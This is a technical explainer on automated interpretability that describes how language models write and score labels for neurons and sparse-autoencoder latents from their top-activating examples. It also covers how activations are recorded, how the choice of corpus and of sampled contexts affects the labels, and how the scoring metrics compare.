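# Writing natural-language explanations of neurons and features from their top-activating examples

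## What the procedure does and what a good explanation is

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe what the internal parts of another respond to. A researcher collects texts that activate one part of a model, shows a sample to a second model, and asks what they have in common. The answer, a short phrase such as "legal clauses", becomes that part's label. Researchers use the labels to find the parts that deal with a given topic, to trace how a model arrives at an output, and to compare different ways of dividing a model into parts.

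### Neurons, latents and their number

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which works on one token's vector at a time. If $x$ is the vector going in, the MLP block computes

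$$a = f(xW_1), \qquad \text{output} = aW_2,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices learned in training and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. The entries of $a$ are the block's neurons, and the value of an entry at a particular token is that neuron's activation there. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the field, count a neuron as having fired when the value is positive.

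Neurons are awkward things to label, because many of them are polysemantic: the same neuron fires on several unrelated kinds of text. The usual account is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and the concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It takes an activation vector $x$ from the model and computes

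$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}},$$

where $z$ is much longer than $x$ and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping nearly all of $z$ at zero, either through a penalty or, in the design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to GPT-4, by keeping only the $k$ largest entries. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. It has its own column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, a direction that the SAE adds to the reconstruction in proportion to the latent's activation. The hope is that a latent, unlike a neuron, stands for one thing.

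GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, has 307,200 MLP neurons. The SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 has 16 million latents, and they cite another, from Anthropic, with 34 million, of which 12 million ever fire. Labelling 16 million latents at five minutes each would take one person more than 650 years of full-time work. Hand-labelled collections are tiny in comparison. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed a collection of 722 latents from two small models, labelled by domain experts. The labels average three words, and 101 of the latents have the same one, "plural nouns". Some of that overlap may be real, since those latents come from many different depths of two models and could well respond to the same property. Still, expert labels are expensive and are not a fine-grained gold standard.

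### One latent from start to finish

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, illustrate the procedure with a latent that fires on words for going back. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through a subject model (the model under study, either Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 9B) with an SAE attached and recorded where each latent fired. This latent fired in passages containing "will return to about its", "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". It did not fire on "frozen pizzas, snacks" or on nearly anything else.

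A latent can fire in thousands of places, far more than fit in a prompt, so the next step is to select some of them. Paulo and colleagues took 40 activating contexts of 32 tokens each, marked the tokens on which the latent fired, and asked the explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, to describe the common pattern concisely. The explainer's label for this latent begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and then mentions a return, reversal or shift. The label is fair but loose, because nearly all the contexts in the illustration are about going *back*, and the first half of the label would fit movement in any direction.

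To test whether a label is too loose, the researchers give it to a scorer model along with contexts that the explainer never saw. The illustration uses five, including "The term 'regression' was" and "baritone Christopher Dylan". The scorer marks each context 1 if it predicts that the latent will fire and 0 if not, here giving 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and a program compares this list with the recorded activations. Because the scorer has no access to the subject model, any accuracy above chance should come from the label.

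### The 2023 study that set the pattern

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, OpenAI, May 2023) introduced this procedure. It used GPT-4 both to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 MLP neurons each, and to score the explanations. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 received the few excerpts on which a neuron fired most strongly, formatted as a list of tokens with their activation values, and wrote a short description. A second call to GPT-4 used the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

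The team did this for all 307,200 neurons and published the results. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, or roughly one neuron in 300. It also conceded that the "vast majority" scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, drew 400 neurons from the release and found an average score of 0.160. Lee and colleagues generated new explanations for random neurons with GPT-4, used a weaker scorer, and got about 0.12. In *Automated Interpretability*, their lecture notes on the paper, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report that scores fell with depth in the network and fell steeply as the subject model grew, which was discouraging for applying the method to models larger than GPT-2.

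The poor explanations were probably due to both the explainer and the neurons. OpenAI found that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote, so the explainer could be improved. Bills and colleagues also searched one layer for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that GPT-4 could explain well. Atkinson and Feucht report that these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The search optimised the same score that it reported, so some of that gain may be an artefact. But the conclusion that neurons are part of the problem has held up. Paulo and colleagues, using different scores, found SAE latents significantly easier to explain than neurons. They also found little difference in quality between explanations from Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human.

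OpenAI listed a more basic limitation that SAEs do not remove, which is that the explanations describe the input on which a neuron fires but not what the neuron does next. A neuron that fires on full stops might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and the top-activating texts would look the same in both cases. A later audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found that even the highest-scoring explanations had high error rates and little causal efficacy.

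The labels from the 2023 release are mainly of historical interest, but *SAE Interprets MoE* (November 2026) still describes the method, having a language model explain each latent from its activating contexts, as common practice. The paper supplements those contexts with other evidence.

### Precision and recall

A label can fail by being too broad or too narrow. While working on the 2023 study, Leo Gao found a neuron that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and noticed that GPT-4's explanations tended to be too broad. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, retells the case as a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". In its version, the label "the word *stop*" is too broad and "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow.

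We can measure both failures by treating the explanation as a classifier that sorts contexts into those where the unit should fire and those where it should not. Recall is the share of activating contexts that the classifier accepts. Precision is the share of accepted contexts that activate the unit.

Suppose a corpus has a million contexts and the word "stop" appears in 1,000 of them, after "don't" in 60 and after "won't" in 40. The latent fires on exactly those 100. The broad label, "stop", matches all 1,000 contexts, so its recall is perfect but its precision is 0.10. The narrow label, "stop" after "don't", matches only the 60, so its precision is perfect but its recall is 0.60.

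Suppose we test the two labels as Paulo and colleagues test theirs, on 100 activating contexts and 100 drawn at random from the rest. Fewer than one in a thousand of the remaining contexts contain a stray "stop", so the random draw will most likely contain none. In that case, the broad label classifies all 200 contexts correctly. The narrow label gets every negative right but only 60 of the positives, for an accuracy of 80%. The broad label therefore scores higher, even though across all contexts it is wrong nine times out of ten when it predicts that the latent will fire.

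This is why Gao and colleagues object that the 2023 score depends disproportionately on recall. They expect the problem to get worse with larger SAEs, whose latents are rarer and more specific. Testing labels on far more non-activating text would help, but they judged that extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the scorer. Instead, they used a cruder kind of explanation, short word patterns with wildcards, which a program can check with little compute. For one latent, the pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, which is typical of a label that is too narrow.

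A drawback of the classifier view is that it ignores activation strength, so a context where the latent barely fires counts as much as one where it fires at its strongest. Paulo and colleagues accept this loss because SAE latents are inactive almost everywhere. A predictor that gave the latent's average non-zero activation where it fires, and zero elsewhere, would already capture most of the variation. This argument is weaker for neurons, which are much less sparse.

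### Simulation, detection and fuzzing scores

Three scores account for most of the published numbers.

For the **simulation score**, the one Bills and colleagues introduced, the scorer reads the explanation and predicts an activation for every token of some test contexts. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat{a}_t$, taken over all the tokens together:

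$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1, with chance at 0. The test contexts are usually a mixture of top-activating and random ones.

For the **detection score**, the scorer receives whole contexts with nothing marked and predicts which ones activate the unit. The result is usually a balanced accuracy, which is the average of the scorer's accuracy on activating contexts and its accuracy on non-activating ones. Some papers instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random activating context gets a higher rating than a random non-activating one. Chance is 0.5 for both measures.

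The **fuzzing score** works on individual tokens. The scorer sees contexts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The marks are on the tokens where the unit fired in some contexts, and on tokens chosen to mislead in others. Random guessing again scores 0.5.

Paulo and colleagues measured chance performance by scoring latents with randomly chosen explanations. The median score was 0.51 for both detection and fuzzing, but a quarter of the random explanations scored about 0.57 or more. An explanation that scores around 0.57 on a single latent may well be worthless, though an average of 0.57 over thousands of latents would be evidence that the explanations are better than random ones.

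The same explanation can score very differently on different tests. For one Gemma latent, the explanation "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. In fuzzing the verbs were marked, so the scorer could see that they were of the right kind. In detection it had to find the right contexts without marks, and the explanation was too vague for that. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of the explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

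A high fuzzing score can also come from the way the test was built. Chen examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents and their labels, and found that the misleading examples tended to have more marks than the genuine ones. A simple rule that was given the number of marks in the misleading examples reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 by counting marks, without using any explanation. The language models that took the same tests averaged 0.838. The models do not seem to have exploited the flaw, at least in the one case Chen could rerun. When Chen evened out the number of marks, the counting rule dropped to chance and a Llama scorer's result hardly changed.

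Comparing scores between papers is riskier. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. Together, these choices changed the scores more than the type of SAE did. Detection was the steadiest of the three scores. Fuzzing was unreliable even when the only change was a paraphrase of the label.

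## Recording activations over a text corpus

Researchers normally run a large text corpus through the subject model only once, and every context given to the explainer and scorer comes from that pass. A latent that never fires on the corpus therefore gets no label, and if only one of a latent's several uses occurs in the corpus, its label covers only that use.

### What to store

For an SAE, the recording program first cuts the corpus into sequences of fixed length (256 tokens in Paulo et al.) and adds the model's beginning-of-sequence token to the start of each. It runs the sequences through the subject model up to the layer where the SAE sits and takes the activation vector at every token. The SAE's encoder turns each vector into a list of latent values, nearly all of them zero. The program saves only the nonzero values, each with its sequence number, token position and latent index.

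Storing only the non-zero activations keeps the files manageable. The SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied have fewer than 60 non-zero latents per token. At roughly 50 per token, 10 million tokens produce 500 million entries, which take up 5 GB at about 10 bytes each. Storing every value of a 131,072-latent SAE for the same tokens, at two bytes each, would take 2.6 TB for a single layer.

Delphi, EleutherAI's library for this kind of work, stores activations in this sparse form, along with the tokens. It splits the files by latent, so that a later program can load a few latents without reading the rest. Because the files contain every firing, a researcher can make most decisions about examples later, without running the subject model again. She can cut contexts of 20 tokens or 200, take the strongest examples or a random sample, and set some aside for scoring. She can also search the stored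 text for passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the latent.

Neurons offer no such saving, because most of a neuron's values are not zero. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so at two bytes per value each token takes up about 0.9 MB, and 10 million tokens take up 9 TB. The usual solution is to keep only a running list of the best contexts. For each unit $i$ and text $d$, the program computes the highest activation anywhere in the text,

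$$s_i(d) = \max_t \phi_i(d_{1:t}),$$

where $\phi_i(d_{1:t})$ is the unit's activation at token $t$, given the tokens up to and including $t$. After each batch, the program merges the new texts with the best $m$ found so far and drops everything below the top $m$. The storage it needs therefore depends on the number of units and on $m$, but not on the size of the corpus. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, built lists of this kind for every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They work at Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for inspecting models.

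However, a top-$m$ list doesn't record how often a unit fires or what its weaker activations look like, so anyone who later wants quantile sampling has to run the corpus through the model again. Choi and colleagues ran into this problem because some of the model behaviour they wanted to understand depended on neurons firing at levels below those in their lists. A compromise that takes few extra resources would be to keep a random sample of each unit's other firings alongside its top list.

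Another option is to store the subject model's raw activation vectors, before an SAE encodes them. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes doing this for 3 billion tokens at one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. The compressed vectors take up about 33 TB, or 11 kB per token, compared with roughly 500 bytes for 50 sparse entries. The advantage of raw vectors is that they can be used to train a new SAE, while a record of latents is useless once the SAE changes.

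At that scale, matching each activation to its token takes work, because fast inference software joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long array and splits long texts over several passes. Goodfire had to write code to reassemble the sequences afterwards. A mistake in this step would be hard to notice because the explainer would still write fluent labels. If every activation were shifted by one position, for example, the labels would describe the neighbouring tokens.

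### How much text

If a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, a corpus of $N$ tokens contains $pN$ activations on average. EleutherAI recommends at least 10 million tokens. In a corpus of that size, a latent must fire on 1 token in 50,000 to give 200 activations.

Two hundred activations may not provide enough contexts to explain a latent and test the explanation. Paulo and colleagues give the explainer 40 activating contexts and use another 100 for testing, for a total of 140. Because activations cluster, 200 of them can easily come from fewer than 140 contexts. For example, a latent that responds to the state of Delaware will probably fire many times in one article about company law and then not at all for a million tokens.

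The average latent easily meets this threshold. With 50 of 131,072 latents active on each token, the mean is about 3,800 firings in 10 million tokens. But firing rates are very uneven, and they fall as dictionaries grow. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of two widths on each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the wider ones had more low-frequency latents. They had expected this, because the wider SAEs had four times as many latents but still only 50 active on each token. With 16 million latents and 50 active on each token, the mean would be 31 firings in 10 million tokens.

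Public labels often rest on less text than this. One Neuronpedia dashboard uses 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, about 3.1 million tokens in total. Its latent, labelled "references to the state of Delaware and its offerings", is active on 0.005% of them, or about 157 tokens. Another latent on Neuronpedia, with a dashboard of the same size, is labelled "instances of the word 'Delilah'" and has a displayed density of 0.000%. If that figure is rounded in the ordinary way, the latent fired on fewer than 16 tokens. The label may well be correct, since a latent for one uncommon name would fire about that rarely, but so few activations leave very little to test it on.

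A latent that doesn't fire at all may be dead, meaning that it never fires on any text, or just rare. If firings were independent, the probability of seeing none in $N$ tokens would be

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

He and colleagues count a latent as inactive if it doesn't fire in 100,000 tokens, and they consider about 10% inactive latents satisfactory. They use this figure to check that training is going well, and acknowledge that it includes very rare latents. The same test would be a poor guide to which latents are worth labelling. A latent that fires on 1 token in 50,000, just often enough to give our 200 activations over 10 million tokens, has a 13.5% chance of not firing in 100,000. Not firing in 10 million tokens is much stronger evidence of inactivity, though a latent that averages three firings in that many tokens would still be missed 5% of the time. The real chance of missing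 a latent is higher because firings cluster.

### Which text, and how long the sequences should be

The choice of corpus can matter more than its size. Paulo and colleagues recorded SAE activations for Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a large collection of web text. They also tried the Pile, a mixed collection that they consider closer to the SAEs' training data. The results below are averages over layers.

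| SAE | Corpus | Sequence length | Fired at most 200 times | Never fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131k latents | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | 30% | 15% |
| 131k latents | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 | – | 5% |
| 131k latents | Pile | 256 | 15% | 1% |
| 16k latents | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | about 10% | – |

For the larger SAE, 15% is nearly 20,000 latents per layer. On the Pile, all but about 1,300 latents fired, so most of the silent ones respond to text that the RedPajama sample didn't contain. Someone who had only the first row would probably have counted all of the silent latents as dead.

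Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE learned more latents specific to its training data than the smaller one did. Width alone would also produce more rare latents, since eight times as many latents share a similar number of activations. Width could explain the difference between the two SAEs on RedPajama, but not the effect of running the same SAE on a different corpus.

Sequence length has a large effect too. The SAEs were trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and recording at that length instead of 256 cut the share of silent latents from 15% to 5%. Presumably some latents depend on something hundreds of tokens earlier, which the shorter sequences cut off. These may also be the hardest latents to explain from a short excerpt. Sequences longer than those used in training appear to do less harm. He et al. ran SAEs trained on 1,024 tokens over documents of 8,192. In the last 1,024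 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and active latents per token rose from 50 to 55.

For the latents that do fire, the corpus made little difference to the scores. The median detection score was 0.74 on RedPajama and 0.76 on the Pile. So a poorly matched corpus mostly reduces how many latents get labels, and affects the measured quality of those labels much less.

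The ideal corpus often isn't available. When OpenAI published a viewer for its GPT-4 latents, it showed activations on a version of the Pile with the copyrighted parts removed, instead of on its internal training data. Willison's *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* quotes the notice about this and describes a latent from the viewer that seemed to respond to three unrelated subjects: divine approval, advice to tell a doctor which medicines you take, and news reaching the Admiralty. The latent may really be a mixture, or the training data may contain clearer examples of whatever connects the three.

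### Transluce's corpus for a chat model

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on both web text and conversations, so Choi and colleagues used both. They combined LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations between people and chatbots, with 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. Each text is at most 95 tokens long, and the first 30 are always the standard opening of a Llama chat, with a system message that gives the date. Web excerpts get this prefix too, so the model processes each one as if a user had just sent it.

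This keeps the model in the setting where people use it, but limits what the recording can find. Only 65 tokens of each text are left after the prefix. For conversations, these are the first 65, usually the user's opening message and perhaps the start of a reply. A neuron that responds to something ten turns into an argument, or to the end of a long answer, would not show up. The web excerpts start at random points in a document, so the model often receives a "message" that begins mid-sentence.

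Choi and colleagues divided the texts into training, validation and test sets of equal size, each half web texts and half chat texts, and built a separate list of top-activating examples from each set. The explainer received only contexts from the training set. They used the validation set to choose among candidate explanations and the test set to evaluate the chosen one on texts not used to write or choose it.

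They also kept two lists per neuron, one for its most positive activations and one for its most negative. The MLP blocks in Llama are gated, which means that each neuron's activation is a product of two terms,

$$\phi_i = \text{SiLU}(w_i^1 \cdot z)\,(w_i^2 \cdot z),$$

where $z$ is the block's input and $w_i^1$ and $w_i^2$ are two vectors of learned weights. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. When the first factor is large, the second can still have either sign, so a neuron can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. The latents of a ReLU-based SAE are never negative and need just one list.

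Choi and colleagues call one of their examples a West/East coast neuron. Its most negative contexts mention Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. Its most positive contexts include "brews from the east coast", a question about the eastern Sierra, and a timestamp with the offset −0500 (US Eastern Standard Time). The Sierra Nevada is in California, so the positive side may have more to do with the word "eastern" than with the coast. A single list ranked by absolute value would have mixed the two sides, and an explainer might have produced the explanation "American places".

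The top positive and top negative activations need not be related. Neuronpedia shows an example from a small model that was trained on Python code and has most of its weights set to zero. One MLP's top negative activations are on the function `sorted`, and its top positive ones are on the keyword `for`. The site labels each side separately.

Transluce's *Neuron Descriptions Generation*, the guide to the lab's published code, estimates that recording contexts for all the neurons takes about 64 hours on two A100 GPUs and produces 427 GB of files. The guide's example command covers one layer and one of the three sets at a time, drawing a million sequences of 95 tokens and keeping the top 100 for each neuron. Of those 95 million tokens, 30 million are the repeated prefix, and the rest are sampled from FineWeb's 10 billion. If all three sets used these settings, saving every neuron's value at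 every token would take about 260 TB.

### Artefacts at the start of a sequence

The beginning-of-sequence marker causes trouble in almost any recording. In these models, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Nothing comes before the marker, so its vector is identical in every text, and often unusually large. If a latent fires strongly there, every sequence in the corpus ties for the highest activation, and the explainer receives an arbitrary set of texts that share only the marker.

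Many SAEs were also not trained on the beginning marker, so a latent's value there is an extrapolation and may mean nothing. He et al. excluded the beginning and end markers when they trained their SAEs. Paulo et al. discarded the activations on Gemma's beginning marker after hearing privately that its SAEs had not been trained on them. Delphi has an option to filter these activations out.

A label that refers to the beginning of a text can also be right. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page, which lists recent output from OpenAI's explanation method, includes a Gemma 2B latent labelled "the beginning of a new text or document". Its context contains the beginning marker, followed by the words "2008 Saab". One could test whether the position or the wording matters by putting the same words in the middle of a longer text and checking whether the latent still fires.

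A shared prefix like Transluce's creates the same problem on a larger scale, because all 30 of its tokens have identical vectors in every text. If a neuron's strongest activation falls in the prefix, its top list is arbitrary unless the ranking ignores those tokens. But a chat model's special tokens mark who is speaking and when a turn ends, so the ranking shouldn't discard *all* of them. Choi and colleagues found 109 neurons with at least one candidate explanation that mentioned a special token, and they adapted their scorer to handle such explanations.

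### The interpretability illusion

Even a clean recording with thousands of activations can lead to the wrong label. In 2021, researchers at Google described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an earlier language model. They took sentences from four sources (Quora questions, a question-answering dataset, Wikipedia and a collection of books) and looked at which sentences from each source most activated each neuron they examined. A neuron's top sentences from one source often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences from another source had a different, equally obvious theme. Someone who looked at only one source would have confidently mislabeled the neuron. The same thing happened with weighted combinations of neurons.

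The researchers traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Suppose that a unit's activation on a sentence with vector $h$ is $w \cdot h$ for some fixed direction $w$. For two sentences with vectors $h$ and $h'$,

$$|w \cdot h - w \cdot h'| \le \|w\|\,\|h - h'\|,$$

so sentences with similar vectors get similar activations. BERT tends to give similar vectors to sentences on similar subjects. Whichever sentence comes first in the ranking, its neighbours in the corpus will therefore rank high too, and the top ten may look coherent even if $w$ is a random direction. The other cause is that a typical corpus covers only a narrow slice of possible English. Each corpus has its own most extreme sentences along $w$, and so its own theme.

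SAE latents should be less vulnerable to this. A neuron always has a top ten, even if its activations mean little, whereas a latent is at zero on nearly all text, so its firing at all is informative. But a latent's label can still reflect the corpus. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a latent that fires on the phrase "living room". When GPT-4o translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was more active on the English than on any translation, and it did not fire on the French at all. With an English corpus, "mentions of living rooms" would look like an excellent label, and the recording would contain no evidence that it is too broad.

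In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested a more abstract concept, whether a question is answerable, using latents from Gemma 2 SAEs on several datasets. The latents transferred inconsistently from one dataset to another. Probes, simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activation vectors, did better than latents within a dataset, but their performance on other datasets also varied greatly. The SAE is therefore probably not the only cause of the inconsistency. A pattern found in one dataset may be narrower than the concept the researcher had in mind.

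Paulo and colleagues obtained similar scores on RedPajama and the Pile, but this doesn't rule out the illusion, which predicts that a latent could receive a different label on each corpus and score well both times. Scores for individual latents are also unstable for reasons unrelated to the illusion, as van der Ben and colleagues found even between the Pile and C4, another collection of general web text. A more direct test is to write the label from one corpus and score it on another, then repeat the scoring on fresh samples of the first corpus to see how much of any drop is noise.

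Mixing several corpora into one pool, as Transluce did, helps less if the recording keeps only a top list, because examples from one corpus can fill it. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 on sorting algorithms and 6 on recipes. In a mixed pool with plenty of code, the top 20 contexts will all be about sorting. Keeping a separate top list for each corpus would preserve both. With a full sparse record, labeling each sequence with its corpus is enough.

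## Choosing which contexts the explainer sees

A latent that fires on 1 token in 5,000 has about 2,000 activations in a recording of 10 million tokens. The explainer's prompt usually holds a few dozen contexts at most, and different selections can produce quite different labels. Researchers mainly disagree about weak activations, which are more numerous than strong ones and often harder to interpret.

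### Ways to fill 40 slots

The simplest procedure ranks a unit's activating contexts by their highest activation and takes the top $n$. Bills and colleagues chose contexts this way, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) still describes a small set of high-activation examples as the standard input. Some explanations on Neuronpedia include the explainer's reasoning from a list of top-activating texts. In one case, the texts mentioned Welsh, Breton and Irish, and the explainer chose Celtic languages and cultures as the explanation.

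A looser version samples at random from a longer list of top examples. One of the baselines in *Circuit Insights* (2025) stores each latent's 1,000 strongest activations and picks 15 of them at random. EleutherAI tried drawing 20 or 40 contexts from the top 200. At the other extreme, a uniform draw gives every activating context the same chance of being chosen, however weakly the unit fires in it. EleutherAI also tested a mixture of 20 contexts from the top 200 and 20 from the whole set.

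Quantile sampling cuts the ranked contexts into bins and takes the same number from each. The bins can hold equal numbers of contexts or cover equal ranges of activation, and the choice matters a great deal. Take 40 slots and ten bins, the numbers in EleutherAI's example configuration, and suppose that a latent fires in 1,000 contexts with these strengths:

| Activation | 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 | 8–9 | 9–10 |
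|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts | 500 | 250 | 120 | 60 | 30 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Equal-count bins hold 100 contexts each, and the program takes four from every bin. With $N$ contexts, $n$ slots and $B$ bins, each context's chance of selection is

$$\frac{n/B}{N/B} = \frac{n}{N},$$

which here is 4%. A uniform draw also gives each context a 4% chance, so the two methods select the same mixture on average. The bins only reduce the variance. In a uniform draw, the number of contexts from the strongest 100 averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1.9, and about one draw in 13 contains no more than one of them. With equal-count bins the number is always 4.

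Equal-width bins give strong activations more weight. If bin $b$ holds $N_b$ contexts, each has a $(n/B)/N_b$ chance of being selected. All four contexts between 9 and 10 get into the prompt, while a context below 1 has a 4 in 500 chance. The expected contents of the 40 slots under each procedure are as follows.

| Procedure | From the 40 contexts above 5 | From the 500 contexts below 1 |
|---|---|---|
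| Top 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 40 at random from the top 200 | 8 | 0 |
| 20 from the top 200, 20 from all | 4.8 | 10 |
| Uniform draw from all | 1.6 | 20 |
| Ten equal-count bins | 1.6 | 20 |
| Ten equal-width bins | 20 | 4 |

A single outlier can distort equal-width bins, though. If the strongest context reached 100 instead of 10, the lowest bin would run from 0 to 10 and contain the other 999 contexts, and eight of the ten bins would be empty. For this reason, Zhang and Wang criticize scoring methods that divide activations into fixed intervals. They use quantile splits instead, which an outlier barely affects.

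Paulo et al. took the idea of quantile sampling from *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic. EleutherAI describes that study's 49 examples as coming "from different quantiles of the activation distribution". Quantiles strictly divide data into equal-count bins, but people also use the word loosely for equal-width bins. EleutherAI does not give the bin boundaries, so it is unclear whether the deciles in Paulo et al. reproduce the original procedure or give weak activations much more weight than it did.

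### The measured effect

Paulo and colleagues compared three procedures on more than 500 latents, giving each label their usual test of 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts. Besides fuzzing and detection, they used an embedding score. For this, a small embedding model turns the label and each context into vectors, and the score is the AUC from ranking the contexts by their similarity to the label. The medians were:

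| Contexts shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Quantiles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Top examples | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| (Random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The gap between 0.73 and 0.77 is small compared with the spread among latents. With quantile sampling, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.69 to 0.87. But with 500 latents, the standard error of such a median is a little under 0.01, so the gap is probably real. The 0.01 difference between the uniform draw and quantile sampling could easily be chance. We should also expect these two to score about the same, because the quantiles here are deciles, which each hold the same number of examples.

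The embedding score ranks top examples first instead of last. This is only weak evidence for using them, because the embedding score has a rank correlation of 0.32 with human ratings, less than half that of fuzzing. It also seems to favour labels that name a topic. One Gemma latent fires on "plus" in sentences on unrelated topics, such as construction costs and potato bread. Its label, about logical operators and conjunctions, had a simulation score of 0.73. Its embedding score was 0.43, worse than chance, because the sentences don't resemble the label in meaning. Top examples tend to produce concise, specific labels, which probably suit an embedding model better.

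The differences come from how accuracy changes with activation strength. Labels written from top examples were better at rejecting non-activating contexts. On activating contexts, all the labels became less accurate as activations got weaker, but those from top examples declined fastest. EleutherAI had earlier found the same overall advantage for broad sampling on GPT-2.

### The buffer latent and the food latent

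Two latents from the Gemma SAE show how each approach can fail. One, at layer 8, activates strongly on the word "buffer". Given the top examples, the explainer wrote a label about the "concept of a buffer", meaning something that separates or protects one thing from another, in physical barriers, chemistry or data processing. That label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection.

From examples across the whole distribution, the explainer wrote a longer and better label, which scored 0.95 and 0.93. It covers words for separation in space or time (buffers, zones, cushions) and also "buff, buffs, or Buffy", the last being the television character. Buffers, buffs and Buffy have little in common except their first four letters, so the latent may just respond to words that begin with "buff". That possibility was hard to see from the top examples because they all involved one kind of "buff" word.

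The other latent, at layer 32, fires on text about food. The explainer labeled it "Descriptions of food or events where food is involved" when shown top examples, and added details about leftovers and about serving and storing food. That label scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. When shown randomly sampled examples, the explainer wrote that the tokens "often precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity". This is true of most English text, and the label scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, hardly better than a random explanation.

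The scores suggest that this latent's weak activations are also related to food. If the test set was like the one in the main experiment, half of its contexts were activating ones, spread evenly over the deciles. Even if the food label was right on every non-activating context, an accuracy of 0.89 requires it to be right on at least 78% of the activating ones. Most of the contexts in a random sample must therefore have fitted the food label too, and the explainer missed what they had in common. One possible reason is that the marked tokens were often words like "of" and "the", with the food mentioned elsewhere in the sentence. If so, a stronger explainer or a different way of marking the tokens might have produced a good explanation from the random sample.

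### Which activations should count

Paulo and colleagues drew their activating test contexts evenly from the ten deciles, so the test set had the same mix of strong and weak activations as the contexts the explainer sees under uniform and quantile sampling. EleutherAI acknowledges that "matching the train and test distribution should lead to higher scores".

According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), Bills et al. found in 2023 that including excerpts with lower activations reduced the scores of GPT-4's explanations. Atkinson and Feucht also report that strong examples worked better than random ones. But the GPT-4 explanations were scored on a mixture of top-activating and random text, which rarely tests an explanation on moderate activations. When OpenAI announced the work by Bills and colleagues, it claimed only that high-scoring explanations account for "top-activating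 behavior".

A label's recall can depend on which contexts we test it on. Suppose a narrow label fits every context in a latent's top two deciles and half of the others. Its recall is 100% if we test it on the strongest contexts, but 60% if we test it evenly across the deciles. Both figures are correct, and which one to use depends on what the label is for.

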